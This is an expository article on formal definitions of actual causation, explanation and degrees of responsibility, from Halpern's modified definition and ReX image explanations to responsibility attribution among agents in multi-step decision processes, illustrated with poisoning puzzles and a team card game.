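# Actual causation and explanation in multi-step and agentic decision processes

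## Actual causes and minimal explanations of a single prediction

Actual causation is the relation between an event and an outcome it brought about on a particular occasion. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists distinguish it from general causation, the tendency of one kind of event to bring about another. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives "smoking causes lung cancer" as an example of a general claim. His example of a claim about an actual cause is that David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for 30 years. The general claim can be true even when the particular one is false, because a smoker's tumour may have a different cause.

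Over the past 25 years, computer scientists have developed formal definitions of actual causes, and they now use them to explain the output of AI systems, such as why a bank's software refused a particular applicant or which part of a photograph led a classifier to label it "ladybug". A single prediction of this kind is the easiest case, because the system takes inputs and produces one output, with no later steps to explain. Many AI systems now act over many steps. A self-driving car revises its plan as it drives, and a language-model agent (a language model that calls tools, reads the results and picks its next action) may take dozens of actions before it finishes a task. In these processes, later actions respond to earlier ones, chance affects what happens, and several agents may contribute to the result. The definitions that researchers apply to them developed from those for a single outcome.

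### Models, contexts and the but-for test

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from other variables and background factors. Suppose the equation for X is X = U + Y, where U is a background factor. If Y is 3 and U is 2, then X is 5, whatever values the other variables take. The equation makes X depend on Y but does not imply that Y depends on X.

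A context describes one occasion by giving a value to every background factor, including chance. Halpern considers only models without feedback, in which the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. In such a model, the context determines the value of every variable, because solving the equations in order gives exactly one value for each.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with that value and leaving the context and all other equations unchanged. This can change variables downstream but not upstream, so moving a barometer's needle to "storm" does not cause a storm.

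We can now state precisely the but-for test that lawyers use. An event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and, for at least one other value x′, the outcome does not occur when X is set to x′ in the same context.

The but-for test gives the wrong answer in cases of preemption, where one cause brings about the outcome but a backup would have done so in its absence. In an example that philosophers have discussed for decades, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. Her throw surely caused the shattering, but it fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later if she had not thrown.

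A model with variables only for whether Suzy throws (ST), whether Billy throws (BT) and whether the bottle shatters (BS) does not distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, since either is enough to shatter the bottle. Halpern therefore adds two variables, SH and BH, for whether Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the intact bottle. SH is 1 if Suzy throws. BH is 1 if Billy throws and SH is 0, because the bottle is no longer intact once Suzy's rock has hit it. BS is 1 if either rock hits.

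| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, and BH stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### Halpern's modified definition

Billy's rock did not, in fact, hit the bottle. Keep that fact in place, take away Suzy's throw, and the bottle survives. Halpern's definition of 2015 builds this move into the but-for test. A set of events X = x, which may have one member or several, is an actual cause of an outcome in a given model and context if it meets three conditions:

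- **AC1.** The events and the outcome all occurred.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, and there are alternative values x′ for X, such that the outcome does not occur when interventions set X to x′ and hold W at the values it actually had.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

The variables in W, held at their actual values, form the contingency. The contingency and the alternative values x′ together form the witness. W may be empty, in which case AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. AC3 excludes irrelevant conditions from a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire.

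The witness for Suzy's throw is ST = 0 with BH held at 0. Billy's throw has no witness. Suzy's rock did hit, so SH can only be held at 1, and holding other variables at their actual values would not make the bottle's shattering depend on Billy's throw.

The modified definition differs from the earlier versions only in the words "actually had" in AC2. In the 2001 and 2005 versions, Halpern and Judea Pearl let the contingency include values that never occurred, such as Billy not throwing his rock. They then needed another clause to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause too, and critics kept finding counterexamples. In one, from Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each set to −1, 0 or 1, and is on when at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. The lamp is on because B and C match, and A plays no part. But if B were at 1, the lamp would depend on A, so the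 earlier versions made A's position a cause of the light. Under the modified definition, B has to keep its actual value or follow its own equation, so A's position is not a cause.

Overdetermination, in which several events each suffice for the outcome, is the other standard problem for the but-for test. An arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have burned the forest down. Neither passes the test alone, and here there is no further fact to hold fixed that would change this. The match and the lightning together are the actual cause, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself. These verdicts also depend on which variables the modeller chooses. If the model includes variables that record how the fire came about, the match and the lightning can each become a separate cause.

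Halpern's river example shows where this gives uncomfortable results. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If killing the fish takes 120 kilograms, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, neither company is a cause alone, but the two together are. If it takes 80, company A is a cause and company B is not part of one, although courts would typically want to treat B as a contributor. Halpern thinks degrees of responsibility and blame handle this better than a yes-or-no answer about causation.

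He does not claim to have proved his definition right, and says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is. He defends it by how it handles the known examples and by its simplicity, which extends to computation. Deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete under the modified definition, which is easier than under either of the earlier ones. The problem is still hard, since the number of possible contingencies doubles with every variable in the model and no known exact method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

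### Three features and a majority vote

Suppose a classifier has three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, and outputs their majority value. All three are "yes", so the output is "yes".

Changing any one feature leaves two "yes" votes, so no single feature passes the but-for test. Holding the other features at their actual values does not change this, since they would have kept those values anyway. Changing any two features flips the output, so each of the three pairs is an actual cause, and each feature is part of two of them. Changing all three also flips the output, but the set of three is not an actual cause because it is not minimal.

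The degree of responsibility, which Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004, gives each feature a number. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) restates it as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the candidate. In the vote, if B changes to "no", the output depends on A, so k is 1 and A has responsibility 1/2. The same holds for B and C. A but-for cause has responsibility 1. Suzy's throw also has responsibility 1 by this count, because BH stays at its actual value and no other variable needs to change. In a unanimous vote of eleven, five others would have to switch sides before one voter decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

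An explanation differs from a cause in that it depends on what the person who asks already knows. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, borrow an illustration from Gärdenfors. Someone wants to know why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. That he worked for years in asbestos manufacturing is no explanation to her if she knew it all along. Halpern and Pearl's definition represents her knowledge as a set of contexts, the ones that she considers possible. Relative to that set, X = x explains the outcome if:

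- in every context that she considers possible, setting X to x brings about the outcome;
- in every such context where X = x and the outcome both hold, at least one of the events in X = x is an actual cause of the outcome or part of one;
- no smaller part of X = x meets these two conditions;
- she considers at least one context possible in which X = x and the outcome both hold.

The explanation is nontrivial if she also considers it possible that the outcome came about without X = x, so that she learns something from it.

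The condition about causes can rule out a candidate explanation even when it guarantees the outcome. Suppose an onlooker knows that Suzy threw a rock and that the bottle broke, but not whether Billy threw as well or, if he did, whose rock arrived first. "Suzy threw" guarantees a broken bottle in every context the onlooker considers possible, but it fails as an explanation because in one of those contexts Billy's rock broke the bottle. According to Halpern and Pass, the explanation in this case is that both of them threw.

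If someone knows the voting rule but none of the feature values, each pair of "yes" features is a minimal sufficient explanation, because two "yes" values guarantee the output whatever the third value is, and one does not. If she already knows that A is "yes", then B's "yes" alone is enough, and so is C's.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides a total effect among contributors. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in S are at their actual values and the rest are at some baseline, here "no". Let the features join one at a time, and credit each with the change that it makes on arrival. The Shapley value of feature i is its average credit over all n! orders of joining:

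φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [v(features before i, together with i) − v(features before i)]

In the vote, the feature that joins second changes the output from "no" to "yes". Each feature comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3.

It may look from this as though causes and explanations always coincide, since both turned out to be pairs. That is a peculiarity of majority rule. With other rules and the same three features, all at "yes", they come apart:

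| Output is "yes" if | Actual causes | Responsibility of each feature | Minimal sufficient explanations | Shapley value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one feature is | all three together | 1/3 | any one feature | 1/3 |
| at least two features are | each pair | 1/2 | any two features | 1/3 |
| all three features are | each feature alone | 1 | all three together | 1/3 |

As causes (the features that would have had to change) get larger, explanations (the features that were enough for the prediction) get smaller. Each feature's Shapley value is 1/3 in every case, because the three features are interchangeable and their shares must add up to the total effect. A user who sees only the 1/3 cannot tell whether a feature was indispensable or one of several that would each have been enough. This matters in practice because SHAP, a widely used family of tools for explaining machine-learning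 models, estimates Shapley values.

### ReX and the sufficient part of an image

Chockler's tool ReX looks for minimal sufficient explanations in photographs, with pixels in place of features. The name stands for "Responsibility-based EXplanations" (Chockler, 2024, in a talk on the tool). *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes its causal model, which is as flat as the one for the majority vote. Each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel shows its original value and 0 if a preset masking value replaces it. One more variable records whether the classifier still gives the image its original label. An explanation is a smallest set of visible pixels that keeps the label when the rest are masked. ReX treats the classifier as a black box, using only the labels it returns for submitted images.

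Trying every set of pixels is out of the question. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 of them. ReX approximates, and two related papers, *You Only Explain Once* (2023) and *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), outline the procedure:

1. ReX divides the image into four parts.
2. It makes altered copies of the image, one for each combination of covered parts, and has the classifier label every copy.
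3. It gives each part a responsibility, which depends on how many parts have to stay visible together to keep the label. A part that suffices by itself gets 1. If the smallest sufficient set has five parts, the pixels in each of them get 1/5.
4. It divides the parts with high responsibility further and repeats the masking there, until the pieces are small enough.
5. It runs the process again, 20 times by default, and combines the results into a map of responsibility over the whole image.
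6. It uncovers pixels in order of responsibility, highest first, and stops when the classifier returns the original label.

The resulting set is sufficient, because ReX has checked it against the classifier, but it may not be the smallest. ReX's developers, Chockler and colleagues, tested it on three standard image collections and a set of partly covered images. Its explanations averaged 3 to 5 per cent of the image, smaller than those of any other black-box tool in the comparison. For one photograph of a ladybug, less than 1 per cent was enough. ReX was about as fast as the quickest of the other black-box tools. It also did better on insertion curves, a standard measure of how quickly the label returns as pixels are restored, and its explanations overlapped less with irrelevant parts of the picture. The developers discount another standard measure, the deletion curve, because they consider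 that it measures the classifier more than the explanation.

ReX's responsibility also differs from the measure that Chockler and Halpern defined in 2004, at least as *You Only Explain Once* describes ReX's count. For the majority vote, both give each feature 1/2. Where any one of the three features is enough, ReX's count gives each feature 1 and the 2004 measure gives 1/3. Where all three are necessary, ReX's count gives 1/3 and the 2004 measure gives 1. Bright pixels on a ReX map are therefore ones that come close to being sufficient for the label, and the model might well give the same label without them.

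Chockler and colleagues treat the pixels of a photograph as independent because the classifier works on data, where no pixel acts on another. Pixels are correlated because the camera recorded objects whose parts go together, but covering half a dog with a patch of colour leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Chockler and colleagues concede that the assumption may fail for models claimed to learn causes and not just correlations. The substitute values are a harder problem. Almost every copy that ReX makes is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, as *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* acknowledges, and a set of pixels that gets the same label against a grey background might get a different one against grass.

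### Which alternative counts

Every but-for test requires a choice of what would have been there instead, and the grey background is one such choice. AC2 is met if even a single alternative removes the outcome. Halpern and Pass give an example in which this seems too permissive. Someone is in a room with a ticking bomb, which a secret 100-digit combination would disarm. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. He could have prevented the explosion by entering the right 100 digits, an action that was open to him, so under the 2015 definition his running away is a cause of the explosion.

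Their own version drops structural causal models and keeps what they take to be the core idea of the definition, that A is a cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B given some true statement C. A and B must both be true, and C must come from a set of permitted statements. If A had been false and C still true, B would have been false. No statement weaker than A may meet these same conditions. Any theory of counterfactuals can now supply the meaning of "would have been". In the philosopher David Lewis's theory, one looks at the possible worlds closest to the actual one in which the supposition holds. The closest world in which the man in the room stays is presumably one where he enters a wrong number, so running away did not cause the outcome, though it would have if he had known the combination.

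Halpern and Pass prove that their definition gives the same results in structural causal models as the 2015 definition when the permitted statements are plain conjunctions of facts about variables. The same holds for their definition of explanation. Their approach also allows causes that contain an "or" and causes that concern beliefs, as in the claim that Alice would have taken the vaccine had she believed that it worked. It also allows backtracking, in which one supposes that an event did not happen and lets its own causes differ too. For example, if neither child feels like throwing in the closest world where Billy does not throw, the bottle survives in that world, and Billy's throw becomes a cause of the shattering. One can rule out this result by adding the actual background factors to C.

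This freedom makes the results depend heavily on which statements are permitted. "Suzy's rock missed or Billy's rock missed" is true of the actual throws, because Billy's did. If the causal model allows it as C, one may suppose that both rocks missed, which makes Billy's throw a cause. With no restriction on disjunctions, everything becomes a cause of everything that happened. The bomb example doesn't wholly favor the new definition either. If the code had a single digit and the man had time for several attempts, running away would seem to be a cause, and Halpern and Pass judge the older definition better in that case.

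### Averages in place of a search

Urbaniak and colleagues deal with the same choice by averaging over many alternatives. Their main example is an imaginary bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. The bank would still have rejected her if she were a man, because she would have failed the credit check, or if her credit were good, because it would not have looked. Neither her gender nor her credit therefore passes the but-for test, as in the case of Suzy and Billy. But if we hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan. No contingency makes her credit decisive in the same way, so her gender is the actual cause. According to Urbaniak and colleagues, SHAP tends to split the responsibility about evenly between the two.

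An exact search for witnesses takes too much computation in large models, so Probabilistic Causal Impact uses sampling instead. It draws values for the chance factors, then a set of features to change, a set of facts to hold at their actual values, and alternative values for the features. It runs the model twice with the same chance factors, once with the chosen features as they were and once with the alternatives. For a yes-or-no outcome, the draw scores 1 if the outcome stays the same in the first run and changes in the second, and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is the average over many draws, counting draws that don't select that feature as 0.

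They try this on a bank whose decisions are partly random. It checks the credit of 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, accepts 5 per cent of the men who fail, and turns down 10 per cent of the women who pass. On average, changing Alice's gender reverses the refusal with weight 0.394, and changing her credit does so with weight 0.298. The published scores, 0.263 and 0.199, are these figures multiplied by 2/3, the share of draws that include the feature. The averages already include that share once, so this looks like double counting, but it doesn't change the ranking. If the credit check can't be held fixed, the method wrongly ranks credit (0.240) above gender (0.210). It therefore ranks the causes of Alice's refusal correctly only if the analyst includes the check among the facts that can be held fixed.

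Credit's score is surprisingly close to gender's. By the model's numbers, about nine tenths of credit's score comes from draws that also change gender. AC3 would exclude most of those draws because the change to credit is unnecessary. If the method changed one feature at a time, gender's score would be roughly four times credit's. Urbaniak and colleagues want credit to keep some of its score, since the bank checks one woman in five and Alice might have been among them. This departs from actual causation, which concerns what happened on the one occasion. If the records show that nobody checked Alice, the women the bank did check are irrelevant to her case.

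In return, Probabilistic Causal Impact can handle much larger models than exact enumeration. With an hour of computing on inexpensive hardware, exact enumeration ran out of time at 17 variables, while Probabilistic Causal Impact reached its limit somewhere between 73 and 145. It identified the correct cause 85 per cent of the time in models of up to 89 variables. Its results matched the exact definition on ten small test cases, including preemption and overdetermination. Urbaniak and colleagues also prove that, under suitable settings, a score is positive exactly when there is an actual cause.

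Sampling can miss a rare witness, and in the worst case finding one takes as much work as the full search. The user also has to supply a complete probabilistic model of the process, whereas SHAP and related methods require much less. The user must then decide how to weight the contingencies and the alternative values, though Urbaniak and colleagues consider the weighting an advantage. For example, someone might drop a match far from a petrol station and set fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which then runs to the pumps. A definition that requires only one witness treats this like a match dropped beside the pump, whereas an average can give the squirrel scenario very little weight.

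### What a single prediction leaves out

Causes and explanations are easier to find in the majority vote and the photograph than they will be elsewhere, because the inputs do not affect one another. When ReX covers a pixel, no other pixel changes, and switching one feature to "no" leaves the other features as they were. The models also represent no events between input and output. With no intermediate events to hold fixed, AC2, the clause that made Suzy's throw count as a cause, has almost no role. The bank's credit check is the one exception, and that single intermediate step was enough to reverse the verdict on Alice.

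There is also only one decision-maker, the classifier or the bank, and it decides once, with no other party reacting to its decision. If another party did react, changing one action while holding the reaction fixed would mean assuming a reaction that the party might not have had to the changed action.

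## Poison, antidote and a card game: causes among actions that respond to one another

Halpern discusses a case of this kind from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin, who would otherwise have left the coffee alone, then adds poison, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The antidote works and the victim survives. Under Halpern's modified definition, the antidote is a cause of the survival, because the victim dies if we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote. Halpern accepts that this verdict is counterintuitive, since there would have been no poison without the antidote. He therefore adds a rule that disregards any witness describing a world less normal than the actual one. The antidote then no longer counts as a cause, because a world where the assassin poisons the coffee against his own plan is less normal.

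In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) argue that the existing definitions pay too little attention to the conditions under which an agent chose its action. They give examples of this problem that the normality rule can't resolve.

### Several agents in one causal model

The setting is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of several agents acting under uncertainty. At each step, each agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the current state, and picks an action. The state and the agents' actions determine the probability of each possible next state. An agent's information state is whatever its choice depends on at a given step, such as its observations so far. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, by which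 it picks an action from that information state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run.

Such a model gives probabilities, which are not enough to answer a question about one particular run. It might tell us how often victims die when the assassin holds back, but not whether this victim would have died. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore rewrite the process as a structural causal model with four kinds of equation, where t is the step and i is the agent:

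| Variable | Equation | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| State | S(t) = g(S(t−1), A(t−1), U) | the previous state, all agents' previous actions, chance |
| Observations | O(t) = g(S(t), U) | the current state, chance |
| Information state | I(i,t) = g(I(i,t−1), A(i,t−1), O(i,t), U) | the agent's previous information state and action, its new observation, chance |
| Action | A(i,t) = g(I(i,t), U) | the agent's information state, chance |

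Each g is a different fixed function, and each U is a separate chance factor. The U's together form the context, so the equations and the context determine the whole trajectory.

To find out what would have happened if agent i had acted differently at step t, we intervene on that action and keep the same U's. The other agents' equations still hold after step t, so these agents respond to the new situation according to their policies. In the photograph, by contrast, covering one pixel left all the others unchanged.

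Any process of this type can be rewritten in this form, usually in several ways, and two versions with the same probabilities can differ in what would have happened in a given run. In their definitions, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the equations and the context. Because they want to identify the decisions that mattered, they allow only actions to be causes or contingencies, while Halpern allows any variable in the model.

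### An assassin with a second chance

In their first puzzle, an assassin can reach a victim's water twice before dinner. His policy is to poison the water unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it the first time, leaves it alone the second time, and the victim dies.

| | First opportunity | Second opportunity | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | poisons | holds back | dies |
| First action changed | holds back | poisons | dies |
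| Second action changed | poisons | poisons | dies |
| First action changed, second held fixed | holds back | holds back | survives |

The early poisoning fails the but-for test by itself, because without it the assassin would have found clean water later and poisoned it then. The but-for definition that Triantafyllou and colleagues use also allows sets of actions. The smallest set that passes the test consists of the assassin poisoning the water early and not poisoning it later, so the definition counts the two together as the cause of death. Triantafyllou and colleagues find it odd to count his later restraint as part of the cause, and it does seem odd.

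Halpern's modified definition does better here. It holds the later restraint at its actual value, and the early poisoning alone is then the cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues trace the problem to the assassin's information. At the second opportunity he saw poisoned water, but if he had held back at first, he would have seen clean water and faced a different choice. From this they derive a property they call Counterfactual Eligibility, under which an action can be part of a cause only if the agent's information state at that step is the same in the witness's world as in the actual run. The later restraint doesn't qualify as part of the cause and should count as a contingency.

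### A bodyguard who cannot win

The second puzzle is a problem for Halpern's account. A bodyguard suspects that someone will try to poison the victim and has enough antidote for only one drink, the water or the wine. The antidote works only if the poison goes into the same drink. The assassin watches where the antidote goes and poisons the other drink. On this occasion the bodyguard protects the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

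| | Antidote | Poison | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | water | wine | dies |
| Bodyguard's action changed | wine | water | dies |
| Bodyguard's action changed, assassin's held fixed | wine | wine | survives |
| Assassin's action changed | water | water | survives |

The assassin's action passes the but-for test and the bodyguard's does not. Under Halpern's definition both are causes, because if we hold fixed the fact that the assassin poisoned the wine, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because whichever drink he protected, the assassin would have seen it and poisoned the other.

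The normality rule does not help either. Given what the assassin wants and sees, a world where the poison and antidote end up in the same drink is less normal than one where they do not. Excluding such worlds removes the witness that makes the bodyguard a cause of the death, but also the one that makes the assassin a cause. The death then has no cause under any of the three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition.

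This time Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute the problem to the minimality condition, AC3, which applies to the cause but not to the contingency. The contingency used to count the bodyguard's action as a cause is the poisoning of the wine, which is a cause by itself. Their second property, Actual Cause-Witness Minimality, requires the cause and the contingency to be minimal together. The bodyguard's and assassin's actions together fail this requirement because the assassin's action would be enough.

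The puzzle rests on a disagreement about what it means to stick to what actually happened. Halpern treats the assassin's poisoning of the wine as a fact that one may hold fixed. Triantafyllou and colleagues reply that he poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water, so the fact does not carry over to a world where the antidote is in the wine. But they can't simply add this stricter reading to Halpern's contingencies, because it would also forbid holding the assassin's restraint fixed in the first puzzle, and the early poisoning would no longer be a cause.

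### Sorting actions by what the agent knew

Their solution is to apply the stricter reading to causes and drop it for contingencies. One can apply the new definition in three steps:

1. Find a but-for cause, that is, a minimal set of actions and a setting of those actions under which the outcome does not occur.
2. Solve the equations with that setting, and compare each agent's information state at the relevant steps with its information state in the actual run.
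3. Put an action in the cause if the agent's information state stayed the same, and in the contingency if it changed.

In the first puzzle, the but-for cause contains both of the assassin's actions. His information state is the same at the first opportunity and different at the second, so the early poisoning is the cause and the later restraint is the contingency. In the second puzzle, the minimal set contains only the poisoning of the wine. The assassin still sees the antidote in the water, so his action is the cause and there is no contingency.

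| | But-for definition | Halpern's modified definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First puzzle | early poisoning and later restraint, together | early poisoning | early poisoning |
| Second puzzle | poisoning the wine | poisoning the wine; protecting the water | poisoning the wine |

The new definition lets a contingency take values that never occurred, which Halpern ruled out in 2015 after a string of counterexamples. Not all of those counterexamples apply to the new definition. In Weslake's lamp, for example, suppose three people set the switches at the same time, unable to see one another. No choice affects anyone else's information state, so the definition allows no contingency, and switch A, which doesn't match the others, is not a cause.

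Triantafyllou and colleagues use the coffee example in their introduction to show what goes wrong with Halpern's definition, but they do not test their own definition on it. The but-for cause of the victim's survival contains both the antidote and the poisoning, since the victim dies only if the antidote is absent and the poisoning still happens. The assassin would then have seen coffee without antidote, so his information state changes and the poisoning becomes a contingency. This leaves the antidote as the cause of the survival, as it is under Halpern's definition. The case has the same structure as the first puzzle, so any definition that gives the intuitive answer to that puzzle will give this unintuitive one. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that one can add the normality rule to their definition, which seems necessary in this case.

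### Suzy and Billy again

Neither the 2022 paper nor its 2023 sequel applies the new definition to Suzy and Billy, so the verdict has to be derived. Suppose that both throw regardless of what the other does. Neither throw passes the but-for test alone, but the two together do. Neither child's information state changes, so both throws belong to the cause and the contingency is empty. The new definition therefore treats the two throws as one joint cause and does not distinguish Suzy, whose rock broke the bottle, from Billy, whose rock arrived too late.

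This result comes from allowing only actions as contingencies, not from comparing information states. Halpern singled out Suzy's throw by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. That fact is part of the state of the world, not an action, so it cannot be a contingency here. Under the same restriction, Halpern's definition also gives the joint cause.

The new definition handles preemption correctly when the backup is an agent's decision. If Billy watches Suzy and throws only if she does not, the case works like the first puzzle, and Suzy's throw alone is the cause. The definition does worse when Billy would throw whatever he saw. Suppose Suzy lobs her rock slowly, and Billy sees this and throws a faster rock that breaks the bottle. The bottle would have survived only if neither had thrown. But Billy would have seen something different had Suzy not thrown, so under the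 definition his throw counts as a contingency and hers as the sole cause, although her rock never touched the bottle.

In the sequel, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) suggest reading Suzy as a car's autopilot, Billy as the human driver who oversees it, and the bottle as an injured pedestrian. In such an accident, it may matter a great deal whose command reached the wheels first.

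One way to deal with this is to check what each action did before applying a counterfactual test. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose this for fleets of robots that take orders from software agents. Every command in their system is a signed message that includes the effect its author commits to. A "production gate" removes any command whose effect did not occur or did not carry through to the state that made the outcome true. Du and Chen apply the counterfactual test, using Halpern's modified definition, only to the remaining commands, and grade each cause as 1/(number of events in the cause and the contingency). If the stated effect of Billy's throw was to hit the intact bottle, the gate would remove the throw, and its grade would be 0. The gate needs a reliable record of which effects occurred, which a log of actions alone doesn't provide.

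### Dividing responsibility among agents

Knowing the causes is not enough to determine how responsible each agent is. Triantafyllou and colleagues start from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which other researchers had adapted to agents. For a given cause and witness, let k be the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency, and let m be the number of the agent's actions in the cause. The agent's degree of responsibility is the largest value of m/k over all causes and witnesses, or 0 if none of its actions is part of a cause.

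In the second puzzle, the assassin gets 1/1 = 1 and the bodyguard gets 0. Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard would get 1/2, because his action is a cause with a contingency of one.

The first puzzle reveals a flaw in the formula. The cause and the contingency contain one action each, so k is 2, m is 1 and the assassin's responsibility is 1/2. If he had planned to poison the water only at the first opportunity, his action would have passed the but-for test and his responsibility would have been 1. Planning to try again if necessary therefore halves his responsibility, even though he does exactly the same thing in both cases.

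Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this incentive by leaving the agent's own contingency actions out of k. If w is the number of those actions, k becomes (actions in the cause) + (actions in the contingency) − w. In the first puzzle, k is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and both assassins get 1.

They change the formula in a second way, too. Taking the largest m/k ignores how many causes an agent is part of, as Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, had pointed out, and an agent with many ways to change the outcome arguably had more power over it. The new formula is a weighted average over all pairs of a cause and a witness:

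responsibility of agent i = Σ b(c) × m(c)/k(c) ÷ Σ b(c)

Here c runs over the pairs, and the analyst chooses the weights b(c). The degrees for different agents need not add up to 1.

The concern about incentives matters in practice if agents know the formula in advance. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers such agents, which weigh a benefit such as a shorter travel time against a penalty for their share of responsibility for a collision. If the formula rewarded having a backup plan, these agents would presumably adopt one.

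### Nineteen explanations of a drawn game

To compare the definitions outside puzzles, Triantafyllou and colleagues used Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids. In their team version, four players are split into two teams, and each player holds cards numbered from 1 to N. Each round reveals a prize card, also from 1 to N, and every player bids one card at the same time. The team with the higher total wins points equal to the number on the prize card, and neither team scores if they tie. The bid cards are then discarded. The team with more points after N rounds wins the game.

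The analysis concerns one team, whose players are called Ag0 and Ag1. Ag0 bids the card that matches the prize whenever it can. Ag1 bids its highest card if the prize is large compared with the average of its hand, and otherwise its lowest. The opponents count as part of the environment. They choose at random among their cards no higher than the prize when their team is ahead, and otherwise among their cards no lower than the prize. Each player's information state consists of its hand, the current prize and whether its team is winning.

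In one game with N = 5, the prizes appeared in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. All four players matched every prize, and the game ended 0–0. Even for this simple game, the new definition gives 19 pairs of a cause and a witness to explain why Ag0 and Ag1 did not win, with nine different causes among them. Triantafyllou and colleagues found these pairs by exhaustive search, leaving out any with more than four actions because larger pairs are hard to understand.

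One cause is Ag0's opening bid of 5. Had Ag0 bid 1 or 2, its team would have won by a point. Giving away the biggest prize helps because it puts the opponents ahead, and they then stop bidding more than the prize is worth, while Ag0 still has its 5.

Ag1's opening bid of 5 is also a cause, but only with a contingency. For instance, the team would have won if Ag1 had opened with 1 and then bid 4 in the second round. Under its policy, Ag1 would instead have bid the 5 it had saved. The new definition counts the second bid as a contingency because Ag1 would have been choosing from a different hand.

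The but-for definition yields the same 19 sets of changes, because the new definition only sorts the actions in each set. The but-for definition puts every action in a set into the cause, which gives 12 different causes. Halpern's definition has a similar flaw in this game, at least by the standard of Counterfactual Eligibility. One of its causes contains Ag0's bids in the second and third rounds and Ag1's in the fourth. But if Ag0 had bid 1 rather than 4 in the second round, it would have entered the third holding 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3.

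The 19 pairs also show how much the weights matter. The following degrees of responsibility come from applying the formulas to the published list of pairs:

| What counts | Ag0 | Ag1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest m/k (Chockler and Halpern) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One pair for each cause | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One pair for each cause and alternative action | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| All 19 pairs equally | 0.32 | 0.61 |
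| All 19 pairs, weighted by the gain in points | 0.29 | 0.66 |

Ag0's responsibility score is twice Ag1's under the first method and less than half of Ag1's under the last. The first method gives Ag0 the full score because Ag0 could have won the game with a single change. Ag1 had more ways to win, including three alternatives to its opening bid, and the methods further down the table give these increasing weight. Triantafyllou and colleagues don't say which method is right. Choosing a single score for each agent requires deciding whether one easy way to avoid the outcome should count more than many harder ones.

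### How often the definitions disagree

Triantafyllou and colleagues then sampled 250 games that the agents failed to win, 50 for each N from 4 to 8, and counted how often the older definitions broke the two properties. In at least half of the games with N = 6, where the two agents take 12 actions in total, Halpern's definition put two or more actions in a cause when they should have been contingencies, and the but-for definition did so with three or more. Halpern's definition also gave four or more causes whose contingencies were larger than the second property allows, in games that mostly had at least 13 causes. The but-for definition can't break the second property because it has no contingencies.

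Some of these surplus contingencies are easy to remove. Halpern's definition accepts a contingency that holds more actions fixed than necessary, so one can require the contingency for a given cause to be as small as possible. This requirement reduced the number of violations considerably, but cases like the bodyguard's remain, where the contingency is a cause by itself.

To see what difference the violations make, Triantafyllou and colleagues corrected the lists of causes and recalculated the agents' degrees of responsibility. In the most extreme game for each formula, the degrees changed by a total of 50 to 112 per cent. The total can exceed 100 because it adds the changes for both agents, each of which can be at most 100. The researchers chose maxima to show how unfair an assignment could become, so the change in a typical game may be much smaller. Chockler and Halpern's formula was the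 most sensitive to violations of Counterfactual Eligibility and the least sensitive to violations of minimality, which changed its results in only one of the 250 games.

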